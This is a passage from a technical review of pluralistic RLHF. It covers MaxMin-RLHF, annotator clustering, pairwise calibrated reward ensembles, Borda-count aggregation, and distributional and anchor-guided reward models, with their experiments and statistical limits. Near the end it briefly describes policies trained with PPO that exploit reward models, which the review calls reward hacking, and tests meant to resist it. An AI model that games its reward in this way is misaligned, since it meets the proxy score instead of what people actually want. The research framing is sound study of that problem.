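where $p_u$ is the share of group $u$ that prefers $y$, and $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the data. If 80% of annotators always prefer A and 20% always prefer B, the model predicts that an annotator will pick A 80% of the time. That is correct for the population, but it is 20 points off for the majority and 80 points off for the minority.

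The theorem concerns how much reward group $u$ loses, by its own standard, when the policy is trained on this average instead of on the group's own reward model. The loss is at least a constant times

$$\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{\beta^2}$$

Here $\epsilon$ measures how much the group's preferences stand out from those of the other groups, and $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. The guaranteed loss is larger for groups that are more distinctive or smaller, and collecting more data from the same mix of people does not reduce it. The published proof appears to drop a square in its last step, where the loss depends on a squared distance but $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$ is left unsquared. Restoring the square makes the bound smaller but still positive.

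### Raising the worst-off group's reward

A separate reward model for each group avoids the averaging, but a single policy still has to serve all the groups. MaxMin-RLHF looks for the policy under which the worst-off group does as well as possible, an idea from egalitarian social choice theory:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})$$

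At each step, the algorithm computes each group's average reward under the current policy, then makes a PPO update using the reward model of the group with the lowest average.

Worst-case optimization takes the lowest score for each response separately. MaxMin-RLHF instead averages each group's scores over prompts and responses before taking the minimum, so a group can do badly on some prompts if it does well on others.

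The comparison between groups also depends on the arbitrary constant in each reward model's scores, since a group whose model has a high constant may never count as worst off.

### Tests with simulated groups

In a small experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write film reviews. Of the simulated annotators, 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is an easy case because the two preferences are compatible.

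The larger experiment used the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu 2 and three pairs of groups with opposing preferences. The first pair disagreed on whether a schoolchild or only a PhD student should be able to understand the answers, the second on whether answers should be concise or very informative, and the third on whether they should be friendly or unfriendly. GPT-4 played all the annotators, following a written instruction for each group.

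A single reward model's accuracy on the minority group fell quickly as the majority's share of users grew. On the first pair of groups, with equal numbers of users, the model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group outnumbered the other two to one, the model's accuracy on the smaller group fell to 49%, and at ten to one it fell to 42%, worse than guessing.

With 30 training users from each group, expectation-maximization placed every user in the correct group after four rounds. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's instruction, preferred the trained policy's answer to the original Tulu model's. In the last column, the first group in each pair is the majority.

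| Groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward model, 1:1 | Single reward model, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple / expert | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| Concise / informative | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one, training with a single reward model left the minority worse off than no training at all. But the clustering experiment used equal numbers from each group, so the 1:1 column is the fairer comparison. In that column, MaxMin-RLHF improves results by between 1 and 8 points. The test set had only 50 prompts, so each percentage has a standard error of about 7 points. MaxMin-RLHF did better for all six groups, so the evidence that it helps is stronger than the evidence for how much it helps.

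The clustering succeeded under ideal conditions. There were two groups, the researchers set $K$ to two, and every member of a group followed the same instruction.

### A test with human annotators

In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) clustered 21 annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters together with a 16-number embedding for each annotator. They then split the annotators into two groups by the similarity of their embeddings and trained a reward model for each group.

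On held-out comparisons, the single reward model picked the preferred summary 52.1% of the time, and the two group models did so 53.2% and 52.7% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, so none of the three models had learned much about people's preferences. Shashidhar and colleagues call the work preliminary and give no error bars.

The groups may also be due to chance. The highest reported similarity between two of these embeddings is 0.45, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Among 21 lists of 16 random numbers centred on zero, about seven of the 210 pairs would be at least that similar. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that the annotators formed two groups or that clustering helped.

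### What else a cluster can capture

Expectation-maximization always returns $K$ clusters, whether or not $K$ groups exist. If $K$ is too small, two groups share a reward model, which averages their preferences. If $K$ is too large, each reward model has less data to learn from, and some clusters may reflect chance. Adding clusters nearly always improves the fit to the training choices, so a developer has to choose $K$ by how well the models predict held-out choices.

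Annotators who have made few choices are easy to assign to the wrong cluster. Suppose two groups disagree on one pair in five, and each annotator follows their own group's preference on those pairs 70% of the time. An annotator who makes 25 choices will see about five pairs on which the groups disagree, and will end up in the wrong cluster about 16% of the time. Getting that below 2% takes about 25 such pairs, or 125 choices. The algorithm of Chakraborty and colleagues also assigns each annotator entirely to one cluster, even when the evidence is weak. The annotator in the earlier example, with products of 0.336 and 0.18, would have only a 65% chance of belonging to group 1 if both groups were equally common.

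*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) describes a way to make clustering less fragile. It uses a shared encoder with one head per cluster instead of one per annotator. During retraining, each cluster's reward model is also trained a little on labels from annotators in other clusters. This stabilizes the small clusters but moves their reward models somewhat towards everyone else's preferences.

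More data will not help if the clusters reflect something other than what people want. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that annotators differ in expertise, attention and consistency as well as in values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotation responses range from stable preferences, through weak ones that depend on context, to answers that reflect no preference at all, and that a developer should find out which kind a response is before deciding how to combine it with others.

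Careless annotators can end up in a separate cluster even when they want the same thing as attentive ones. A confident reward model, which gives one response in each pair a 90% chance, is badly wrong on half the choices of an annotator who picks at random. A reward model that predicts 50% for every pair fits that annotator better. Random choosers therefore tend to be assigned to the least confident reward model, and training on their choices makes it even less confident.

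This would be a problem for MaxMin-RLHF, which optimizes for the cluster with the lowest average reward, however small that cluster is. If the scores are centred at zero, the hurried cluster's average reward stays near zero whatever the policy does, while the attentive cluster's average rises with training. The hurried cluster then has the lowest average, and further updates optimize a reward model that is mostly noise.

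It is harder to judge whether clusters based on response length reflect real preferences. Length is visible in every comparison, so annotators can choose by it very consistently, and the concise and informative groups above differed largely in length by design. Some annotators do want short answers, but others may pick the longer response because it looks thorough, without reading it closely. Both habits produce stable clusters, but a reward model trained on the second group would reward padding. Clusters based on length could also hide differences that matter more to the annotators.

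### Matching the vote shares instead

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) object to fixed groups for a different reason. They argue that people's preferences depend on context, so two annotators who agree about medical advice may disagree about jokes. Their method uses no groups or annotator identities, only the share of annotators who preferred each response.

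Their criterion, pairwise calibration, is that for every pair of responses, the share of ensemble members that prefer one should equal the share of annotators who do. Give member $j$ a weight $\alpha_j$, with the weights adding up to 1. The ensemble's share for $y$ over $y'$ is then

$$\hat p(x,y,y') = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j \, \mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y) > r_j(x,y')\big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if member $j$ scores $y$ higher and as 0 otherwise. If $p^*$ is the true share of annotators who prefer $y$, the ensemble is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated when the average of $(\hat p - p^*)^2$ over prompts and pairs of responses is at most $\varepsilon$.

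If 75% of annotators prefer A and 25% prefer B, an ensemble of four equally weighted members is calibrated on that pair when three members score A higher and one scores B higher. If all four score A higher, A's share is 100% and the squared error is $0.25^2 = 0.0625$. If they split two against two, the error is also 0.0625. The sizes of the scores don't matter, so the arbitrary constants that cause problems for the minimum and the variance penalty don't affect this error.

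Halpern and colleagues propose training a separate policy on each member instead of merging the members into one reward. A system could then show the user several answers, let the user choose a policy, or pick a policy at random in proportion to its weight. With random selection, about a quarter of users would receive an answer from the policy that prefers B.

### How many members, and how extreme?

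An ensemble with one member for every annotator would be perfectly calibrated but far too large. Halpern and colleagues prove that for any $\varepsilon$ there is an ensemble of at most

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{1}{4\varepsilon} \right\rceil$$

members that is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated. The proof works like an opinion poll. Pick $k$ annotators at random and use each one's own preferences as a member. On a pair where a share $p^*$ prefers $y$, the expected squared error of the sample is $p^*(1-p^*)/k$, which is never more than $1/(4k)$. Since the average over random samples is that low, at least one sample must do as well. As in a poll, the size of the population is irrelevant. An error of 0.01, a typical gap of 10 percentage points, needs 25 members, and with eight members the guarantee is about 0.031, or 18 points.

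A developer can't use the proof to build the ensemble, because nobody observes an annotator's preferences over all possible responses. Halpern and colleagues also show that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently as the number of responses grows. This holds even for a single prompt when every vote share is known exactly.

Another worry is that an ensemble could match the votes by including members with extreme views that few people share. A member's disagreement score is the probability that it and a randomly chosen annotator prefer different responses in a random pair. A member is an outlier if its score exceeds $\beta$ times the lowest score any reward model could achieve, plus $(\beta+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The developer chooses this $\beta$, which must be at least 2 and is unrelated to the KL coefficient. Outliers can hold at most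 $1/(\beta-1)$ of the total weight, and removing them leaves an error of at most $(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + 1/(\beta-1))^2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\beta = 5$, outliers hold at most 25% of the weight, and removing them leaves an error of at most about 0.12.

This guarantee is useful only when people mostly agree. In one dataset that Halpern and colleagues used, 63% of annotators on average chose the majority's response, so even the best reward model would disagree with a random annotator at least 37% of the time. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\beta = 2$, an outlier would need a disagreement score above $2 \times 0.37 + 3 \times 0.1 = 1.04$. The score is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so no member could count as an outlier, however strange its preferences.

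### Fitting the members one at a time

Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble one reward model at a time. They train the first model on vote shares rather than majority labels. They then compute the remaining error on each pair, train the next model to predict it, and reset all the weights to minimize the total error.

On the 75/25 pair, the first model prefers A, so the ensemble's predicted share for A is 100% and the remaining error is −0.25. The second model can only output a number between 0 and 1, so the closest it can get to −0.25 is 0, which means preferring B. Weighting the two models 0.75 and 0.25 then reproduces the vote exactly. Later models mainly fit the pairs where the ensemble is still furthest from the votes.

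They tested the method on each of four datasets, using eight members fine-tuned from the same 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 language model.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Average votes per comparison | Average share choosing the majority's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |

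The votes in PersonalLLM come from existing reward models, and the votes in the other three datasets come from people. The benchmark was an ideal single reward model that always ranks the majority's choice higher, which has an error of 0.0625 on a pair where the vote splits 75/25. This ideal model is given the majority's choice on the test pairs in advance, so a real reward model judged in the same way would do worse. On all four datasets, ensembles of two to four members had a lower error than the ideal model on new prompts, and the gains levelled off at about six members.

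The comparison does not use the sizes of an ordinary reward model's scores, which can also predict vote shares. If 75% of annotators prefer A, a Bradley-Terry model that scores A 1.1 points higher predicts that share with zero squared error. The benchmark still fits the purpose of Halpern and colleagues, because a policy trained hard against such a model will produce A nearly every time. But the experiment does not show that an ensemble predicts vote shares better than a single model that outputs probabilities.

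The researchers tested whether the members had learned different preferences by having each one rank 100 generated responses to each of 50 prompts. They compared the rankings using a normalized Kendall's tau, which measures how often two rankings order a pair of responses the same way. A score of 0 means the rankings are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical. The researchers judged the members distinct on all four datasets, though the members were most similar on Reddit TL;DR, the smallest dataset.

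Ensemble members can rank answers differently without representing different groups of people. The scoring layers that Banerjee and colleagues trained on identical labels also disagreed widely, and fitting each member to the errors of the earlier ones is designed to make the members differ. The sample answers that Halpern and colleagues print differ mainly in tone, emphasis and length. Five members all favored cautious, neutral answers to a question about whether the Bible is based on facts, and one of those answers was a single short sentence. The first and fifth members chose the same answer to a question about the hardest sport.

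### Different ensembles can fit the same votes

Even a perfectly calibrated ensemble may misrepresent the people who voted. Suppose that 75% of annotators prefer A to B, 75% prefer A to C, and they are evenly split between B and C. Both of these four-member ensembles match all three votes exactly (each entry ranks the responses from best to worst):

| Member | First ensemble | Second ensemble |
|---|---|---|
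| 1 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, C, B | A, C, B |
| 3 | A, B, C | A, C, B |
| 4 | C, B, A | B, C, A |

In both ensembles, a member with a quarter of the weight ranks A last. That member ranks C first in one ensemble and B first in the other, so a developer who wants to give the minority its preferred answer can't tell from the votes whether that answer is B or C. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and aim to find any ensemble that fits the votes, rather than the true one.

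*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, reports that, in general, pairwise choices alone do not determine the mix of annotator types, and that identifying it requires rankings of three or more responses. In the example, asking annotators to rank A, B and C would identify the mix. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that without information about who made each choice, no method that minimizes an average loss over the data can reliably estimate how much the score difference between two responses varies across annotators. Reward models are normally trained with such methods.

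Strong assumptions can sometimes make up for missing annotator labels. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) describes a toy experiment in which a mixture model recovered two annotators' separate preferences from choices that didn't identify who made them. The model was given the correct number of annotators and the correct formula for how each one chooses, neither of which a developer would normally know.

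Vote shares also can't distinguish a minority with stable preferences from labelling noise. Halpern and colleagues assume that every annotator has fixed preferences, so each vote for B counts as the view of someone who prefers B. Coste and colleagues made noisy labels by reversing a gold model's preference on 25% of pairs. If several annotators labelled each pair with errors at that rate, the votes would average 75/25 in favor of the better response. An ensemble with three members that rank everything correctly and one that ranks everything backwards would be perfectly calibrated to those votes, even though no annotator has the fourth member's preferences.

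Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous either-or votes cannot resolve this ambiguity, however many there are. A 50/50 vote may come from two firmly opposed camps, from people who all answer inconsistently, or from people with no preference whom the form forces to choose. Asking the same annotator again distinguishes firm views from the other two possibilities. If $D_{\text{diff}}$ is the chance that two different annotators disagree about a pair and $D_{\text{same}}$ is the chance that one annotator gives two different answers, then

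$$D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $\tau$ is the variance of annotators' average answers, with a vote for A counted as +1 and a vote for B as −1. On a 75/25 pair, two different annotators disagree 37.5% of the time. If a quarter of annotators firmly prefer B, nobody changes their answer and the difference is 37.5 points. If everyone picks A three times out of four, the same person also disagrees with themselves 37.5% of the time and the difference is zero. Repeated questions do not separate inconsistent annotators from indifferent ones, but Saravanan and colleagues show that letting annotators decline to choose reveals how many have no preference. They tested their estimates only on synthetic data, and the formula assumes that the two answers are independent given the annotator's views. An annotator who remembers the first answer and repeats it would make noise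 look like a firm preference.

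## Can one reward model predict the spread of annotators' judgments?

Training an ensemble on different people requires several reward models and usually a record of who made each choice. A distributional reward model is a single model that can learn from anonymous choices, and all the data train the same network. It predicts a range of possible scores for a response and the probability of each. The wider the range, the more people are predicted to differ in their judgments of the response.

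The predicted range can match real differences between annotators only to the extent that their anonymous choices reveal those differences. An ordinary reward model also learns from anonymous choices, and it combines conflicting ones by a rule that its developers may not have intended.

### How an ordinary reward model settles conflicts

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity, the date, the instructions the annotator was following and momentary lapses of judgment.

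Their example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This is slightly better for the majority and much worse for the students who need the money. The reward model doesn't receive the family's income, so it merges both groups' choices into one score.

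Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it merges them by Borda count, an old voting rule. For $m$ possible responses to a prompt, the Borda count of response $y$ is its average share of the vote:

$$BC(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{y'} p(y \succ y')$$

Here $p(y \succ y')$ is the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $y'$, and a response's comparison with itself counts as one half. By the theorem, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count if the data is unlimited, pairs are chosen uniformly at random and the model can give each response any score.

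The proof rests on a property of the best-fitting scores. Leaving aside a small regularization term, the training loss is lowest when every response satisfies

$$\sum_{y' \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big) = \sum_{y' \neq y} p(y \succ y')$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $y$ if it is compared once with every other response, and the right side is the average number of wins $y$ gets. A response with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so the scores must rank the responses in the same order as their actual win rates.

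This order can differ from the order of average value, as it does in a population that Siththaranjan and colleagues construct. Three groups assign these values to responses A, B and C:

| | Share of people | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Group 2 | 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Group 3 | 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

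A has by far the highest average value, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the other two. But B has the highest Borda count because 90% of people prefer it to C. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put B about 0.15 points ahead of A, which predicts that only 46% of people prefer A to B. A policy trained on these scores would favor B.

The result also depends on which responses are compared. Without C, A would win. Annotators can exploit this. If everyone in group 1 falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would fall to 0.40 and A would come first.

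The Borda count ignores how strongly people feel. A response's count is the share of responses that each person ranks below it, averaged across people. Group 1 would contribute just as much to A's count if it valued A at 4 instead of 10. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this can be good or bad. It hurts the low-income students, but giving full weight to intense preferences could let a small group with extreme views decide the outcome.

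No other way of training on comparisons can reliably recover average value. Suppose everyone values response A at 0, while half value response B at 3 and half value it at −1. B is better on average, but the vote is 50/50. If the two halves value B at 1 and −3 instead, B is worse on average, and the vote is still 50/50. Knowing who made each choice would not help here, because each person chooses the same response in both cases.

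If hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response, then under mild conditions the reward model learns to rank responses by their average value. The ranking can be wrong when some responses divide people more than others, so a model that also predicts the spread might help.

### Predicting a distribution instead of a score

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose two versions of such a model. The mean-and-variance version has two outputs for each response, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, which together define a normal distribution of scores. To predict a choice, it treats the two responses' scores as independent draws from their distributions:

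$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x,y) - \mu(x,y')}{\sqrt{s(x,y)^2 + s(x,y')^2}}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. As with an ordinary reward model, training minimizes the average of $-\log P$ over the recorded choices. If the means are one point apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of annotators will choose the response with the higher mean. With standard deviations of 2, it predicts 64%.

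The categorical version assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores between 0 and 1. The predicted chance that $y$ wins is the total probability of all score pairs in which $y$ scores higher, plus half the probability of a tie. This version can represent two opposed groups of annotators by putting half of a response's probability near 0 and half near 1, while a normal distribution can only represent them as one wide peak.

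Neither version is meant to measure ignorance. In the terms used earlier, the predicted variance is an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

For a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues summarize the effect of hidden context with an explained-variance measure borrowed from regression:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu] + \mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

The numerator is the variance of the mean scores across responses, and $\mathbb{E}[s^2]$ is the average predicted variance of a single response. If these are 3 and 1, $r^2$ is 0.75, and under the model, hidden context accounts for a quarter of the variation in value.

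They tested the measure on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. When a reward model is trained on both parts, the criterion behind each label is hidden context. In the original data, the models could infer the criterion from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behavior. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original annotator, the two agreed 63% of the time.

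| Training data | $r^2$, mean-and-variance | $r^2$, categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions gave the combined data the lowest $r^2$, so the measure detected the hidden criterion. But the value for each dataset depends heavily on the version. For helpfulness alone, the categorical model gave 0.63, which is closer to the other model's value for the combined data than to that model's value for helpfulness. A developer can use $r^2$ to compare datasets with the same kind of model, but shouldn't read $1 - r^2$ as the share of variation that comes from differences between people.

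Anonymous votes would not be enough to isolate that share anyway, because hidden context includes noise as well as values. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers read the responses with high predicted variance to find out what causes it. They also test using the low end of the predicted range as a cautious reward.

### Variance within a model and gaps between models

A distributional reward model can still be wrong because it was trained on too little data. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) try to measure this source of error separately by combining a distributional model with an ensemble. Their model (URM) predicts a normal distribution for each of several attributes of a response, such as helpfulness and coherence. The reward is a weighted sum of the attribute scores, and the sum of the attributes' variances estimates the aleatoric uncertainty.

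The ensemble, URME, has three such models, which differ in their random seeds, the starting values of their final layers and the batches of data they train on. URME estimates epistemic uncertainty as the largest gap between any two members' scores. If a response divides people, every member should predict a wide distribution for it. If a response is unfamiliar, the members' distributions should be centred on different scores.

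URM learns from HelpSteer2's ratings of single responses instead of from comparisons. For an attribute with rating $R$, the loss is, up to a constant,

$$\log s + \frac{(R - \mu)^2}{2s^2}$$

A larger $s$ reduces the penalty for missing the rating but increases the first term, so the best $s^2$ equals the average squared error. If four responses that the model can't distinguish receive ratings of 4, 4, 4 and 0, the best fit is a mean of 3 and a variance of 3. The variance would be the same whether the annotator who gave the 0 had different tastes, made a mistake or noticed a factual error that the model can't detect.

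Lou and colleagues' test shows the third possibility. They used numerical calculations as unfamiliar material because language models are poor at them. The gaps between ensemble members were much larger on these questions than on familiar ones, as intended, but so was the variance predicted by a single URM. Arithmetic has right answers, so people's tastes are unlikely to explain the extra variance. The supposedly aleatoric part was also measuring the model's lack of knowledge. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to distinguish and argue that a high value of either means the prediction is unreliable.

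That view works well for selecting training data. Discarding responses with high uncertainty raised accuracy on held-out comparisons. In one experiment, URM ranked a policy's responses, and the policy then trained on the resulting pairs with DPO over several rounds. Training on all the pairs could make the policy worse, but with only the less uncertain half, it did better than with a reward model recommended for that policy. Another experiment trained a policy with PPO and penalized responses whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. Without the penalty, GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's responses to the starting model's 60.2% of the time, and all three thresholds tested gave a higher win rate. But if people really are divided about a response, a wide distribution is a correct prediction, and this filter would discard the response anyway.

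Predicting a distribution did little for accuracy. An existing reward model scored 84.4% on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 response pairs. Further training on HelpSteer2 with ordinary single scores raised its accuracy to 88.3%, while URM trained with the loss above reached 87.6%. Another version of URM reached 89.9%. It was trained to minimize the squared distance between the rating $R$ and a random score $\mu + \alpha s$, with $\alpha$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. The average of that loss is $(\mu - R)^2 + s^2$, which is lowest when $s$ is zero, so it trains the model to predict no spread. Lou and colleagues therefore used the version trained with the loss above wherever they needed the uncertainty.

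### Why comparisons leave the variance undetermined

Ratings have a fixed scale, so a spread of two rating points has a definite meaning. Comparisons don't provide one. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show that the mean-and-variance model makes exactly the same predictions after either of two changes:

- adding the same constant to every mean
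- multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number

The first is the same arbitrary constant as in Bradley-Terry models. The second arises because the model can now adjust its noise. If two responses have means of 2 and 1 and standard deviations of 1, the model predicts that 76% of annotators prefer the first. Means of 20 and 10 with standard deviations of 10 give the same prediction.

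This matters for a disagreement penalty. Suppose response A has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and response B has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting half the variance gives A 1.5 and B 0.875, so A ranks higher. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by four leaves every predicted choice unchanged, but A's penalized score becomes $8 - 8 = 0$ and B's becomes $4 - 2 = 2$, so B ranks higher. A penalty proportional to the standard deviation would avoid this reversal, because the penalized scores would also be multiplied by four.

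The problem is worse across prompts, because the multiplier, like the constant, can differ from prompt to prompt without changing any predicted choice. With one pair per prompt, the vote determines only the ratio of the gap between the means to the combined standard deviation. Anything more the model learns about the spread must come from similarities between prompts.

### Fixing the scale with two anchors

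Fang and colleagues add a second kind of label, which records whether a single response clears a low bar $t_1$ and a high bar $t_2$. In effect, each response is bad, normal or good. If scores follow a normal distribution, the share of judgments that put a response above bar $k$ is

$$q_k = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu - t_k}{s}\right)$$

Two bars give two equations for the two unknowns. Writing $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, the solution is

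$$s = \frac{t_2 - t_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = t_1 + s\,z_1$$

Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1. If 84% of judgments put a response above the low bar and 16% put it above the high bar, then $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = -1$, which gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the shares for a second response are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2, so annotators disagree more about the second response.

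Training minimizes the comparison loss plus a multiple of the loss for predicting the three quality labels. Fang and colleagues prove that the estimated means and standard deviations approach the true ones as both kinds of data grow. The smaller dataset limits the accuracy, so many comparisons can't make up for few quality labels. In simulations with known true values, the method recovered both the means and the standard deviations, while a Gaussian model trained on comparisons alone did not.

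Fang and colleagues ran their tests on real data with four datasets: HelpSteer3, plus MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and PersonalLLM, which Halpern and colleagues had also used. None of the four had suitable quality labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them automatically. They scored every response with either Skywork, an existing reward model, or one of two DeepSeek language models acting as judges, and put the bars at the 25th and 75th percentiles. The table gives accuracy in percent for reward models built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. PPE-P is a second benchmark.

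| Reward model | MultiPref, RewardBench | MultiPref, PPE-P | HelpSteer2, RewardBench | HelpSteer2, PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, vote shares | 72.6 | 60.4 | 87.1 | 60.4 |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 69.0 | 59.9 | 85.1 | 60.0 |
| Gaussian, no anchors | 78.3 | 60.9 | 88.2 | 60.4 |
| Anchors from Skywork | 82.9 | 61.3 | 88.0 | 61.5 |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 60.5 | 88.8 | 61.8 |
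| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.1 | 61.0 | 87.6 | 61.3 |

Anchors raised RewardBench accuracy by 2 to 5 points over the plain Gaussian model when the training data was MultiPref. With HelpSteer2, they made almost no difference on RewardBench and added about a point on PPE-P.

The anchors may also help because their labels reflect the judge's opinion of quality, regardless of variance. Skywork on its own scores 93.1% on RewardBench, higher than any model in the table. No baseline received the same labels without predicting a variance, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Copying the judge can't fully explain the results, though, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores only 81.7% on RewardBench and both models trained with its labels scored higher.

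To test for reward hacking, Fang and colleagues used PPO to train a 1-billion-parameter policy against reward models trained on MultiPref. A separate 13-billion-parameter reward model, used as the gold standard, scored the policy's responses to 500 held-out prompts. The policy's gold score soon fell when it was trained against the plain Gaussian model or the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels, but it stayed high throughout training against the anchored models. The anchored models also did best in best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 64 responses, where choosing responses by a low quantile of the predicted distribution gave higher gold scores than choosing by a higher one.

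These results are useful against reward hacking, but the gold standard is a single model, as it was for Coste and colleagues, so the test can't show whether avoiding responses with a wide predicted spread hurts anyone.

The accuracy benchmarks also don't compare the predicted spread with the spread of annotators' votes, and the two may well not match. The proof assumes that quality labels come from the same varied judgments as the votes, so that 69% of people might put a response above the low bar, but in the experiments one automated judge labelled each response once. The anchor loss then favors a small standard deviation wherever the judge's label is easy to predict, even if people disagree about the response. Fang and colleagues also discarded every pair with a tied vote, which removed some of the most contested pairs from the data.

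Quality labels from many annotators would come closer to what the proof requires, but they would also bring back the problem that annotators use rating scales differently.

### Using a scale of ratings

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses the same three quality labels with a categorical model. A language model assigns a probability to each whole-number rating that a response could receive. The predicted chance that response $y$ beats $y'$ is

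$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sum_{k} p(k \mid x,y) \sum_{j<k} p(j \mid x,y')$$

where $p(k \mid x,y)$ is the probability that $y$ has rating $k$. The quality labels then train the model to place most of a response's probability in the low, middle or high part of the scale.

The largest gains are in accuracy. A version built on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 averaged 74.2% on four benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o, the best public model listed. Adding the quality labels changed the average by less than a point.

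The paper argues that the model can also capture disagreement, because its distribution can have several peaks. But its formula, unlike the categorical model of Siththaranjan and colleagues, gives neither response credit for a tie. Suppose annotators are evenly split on a pair and the model trains on all their choices. The loss is lowest when each response wins half the time and ties never happen. One solution puts $y'$ in the middle of the scale and splits $y$ between the top and the bottom, which looks like two opposed groups of annotators. The same solution would minimize the loss if every annotator were indifferent and had picked at random. If the developer has already reduced the votes to majority labels, no disagreement is left for any of these models to learn.

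### What one distribution leaves out

The formulas above treat the scores of two responses as independent draws, but one annotator judges both, and people who like one joke often like another. Suppose half of an audience enjoys jokes and half doesn't:

| | Joke A | Joke B | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who enjoy jokes | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| People who don't | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Everyone prefers joke A to joke B. Half the audience prefers both jokes to the plain answer, and the other half prefers the plain answer. A distributional model with the correct distribution for each response would predict that only 75% prefer joke A to joke B, because it could draw a score of 1 for A and 9 for B. The model could instead fit all three comparisons perfectly by giving the jokes fixed scores of 6 and 5 and the plain answer a score of either 0 or 10. Training would favor these scores, and a variance penalty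 would then lower the reward of the plain answer but not of either joke. Two reward models, one trained on each half of the audience, would each rank the three responses correctly for its half.

A distributional reward model loses more information across prompts. Suppose a policy gives one response to each of ten prompts, and 30% of people dislike each response. The same 30% might dislike all ten while everyone else is content, or the dislikes might be evenly shared, so that each person dislikes three. The model predicts the same ten distributions in both cases. MaxMin-RLHF could not use those distributions to find the worst-off group, because it needs each group's average reward over many prompts. In the first case, an ensemble member trained on the dissatisfied 30% would give low scores to all ten responses.

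## Do reward models from different annotators make different mistakes?

Reward models trained on different annotator groups can learn different preferences, for example if one group wants short answers and another wants long ones. They can also make different mistakes about the same preference. For example, both groups may dislike invented facts, but only one group's model detects them. Only different mistakes protect directly against reward hacking, because a response that one model wrongly scores highly then gets a low score from another.

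### Different aims, same mistake

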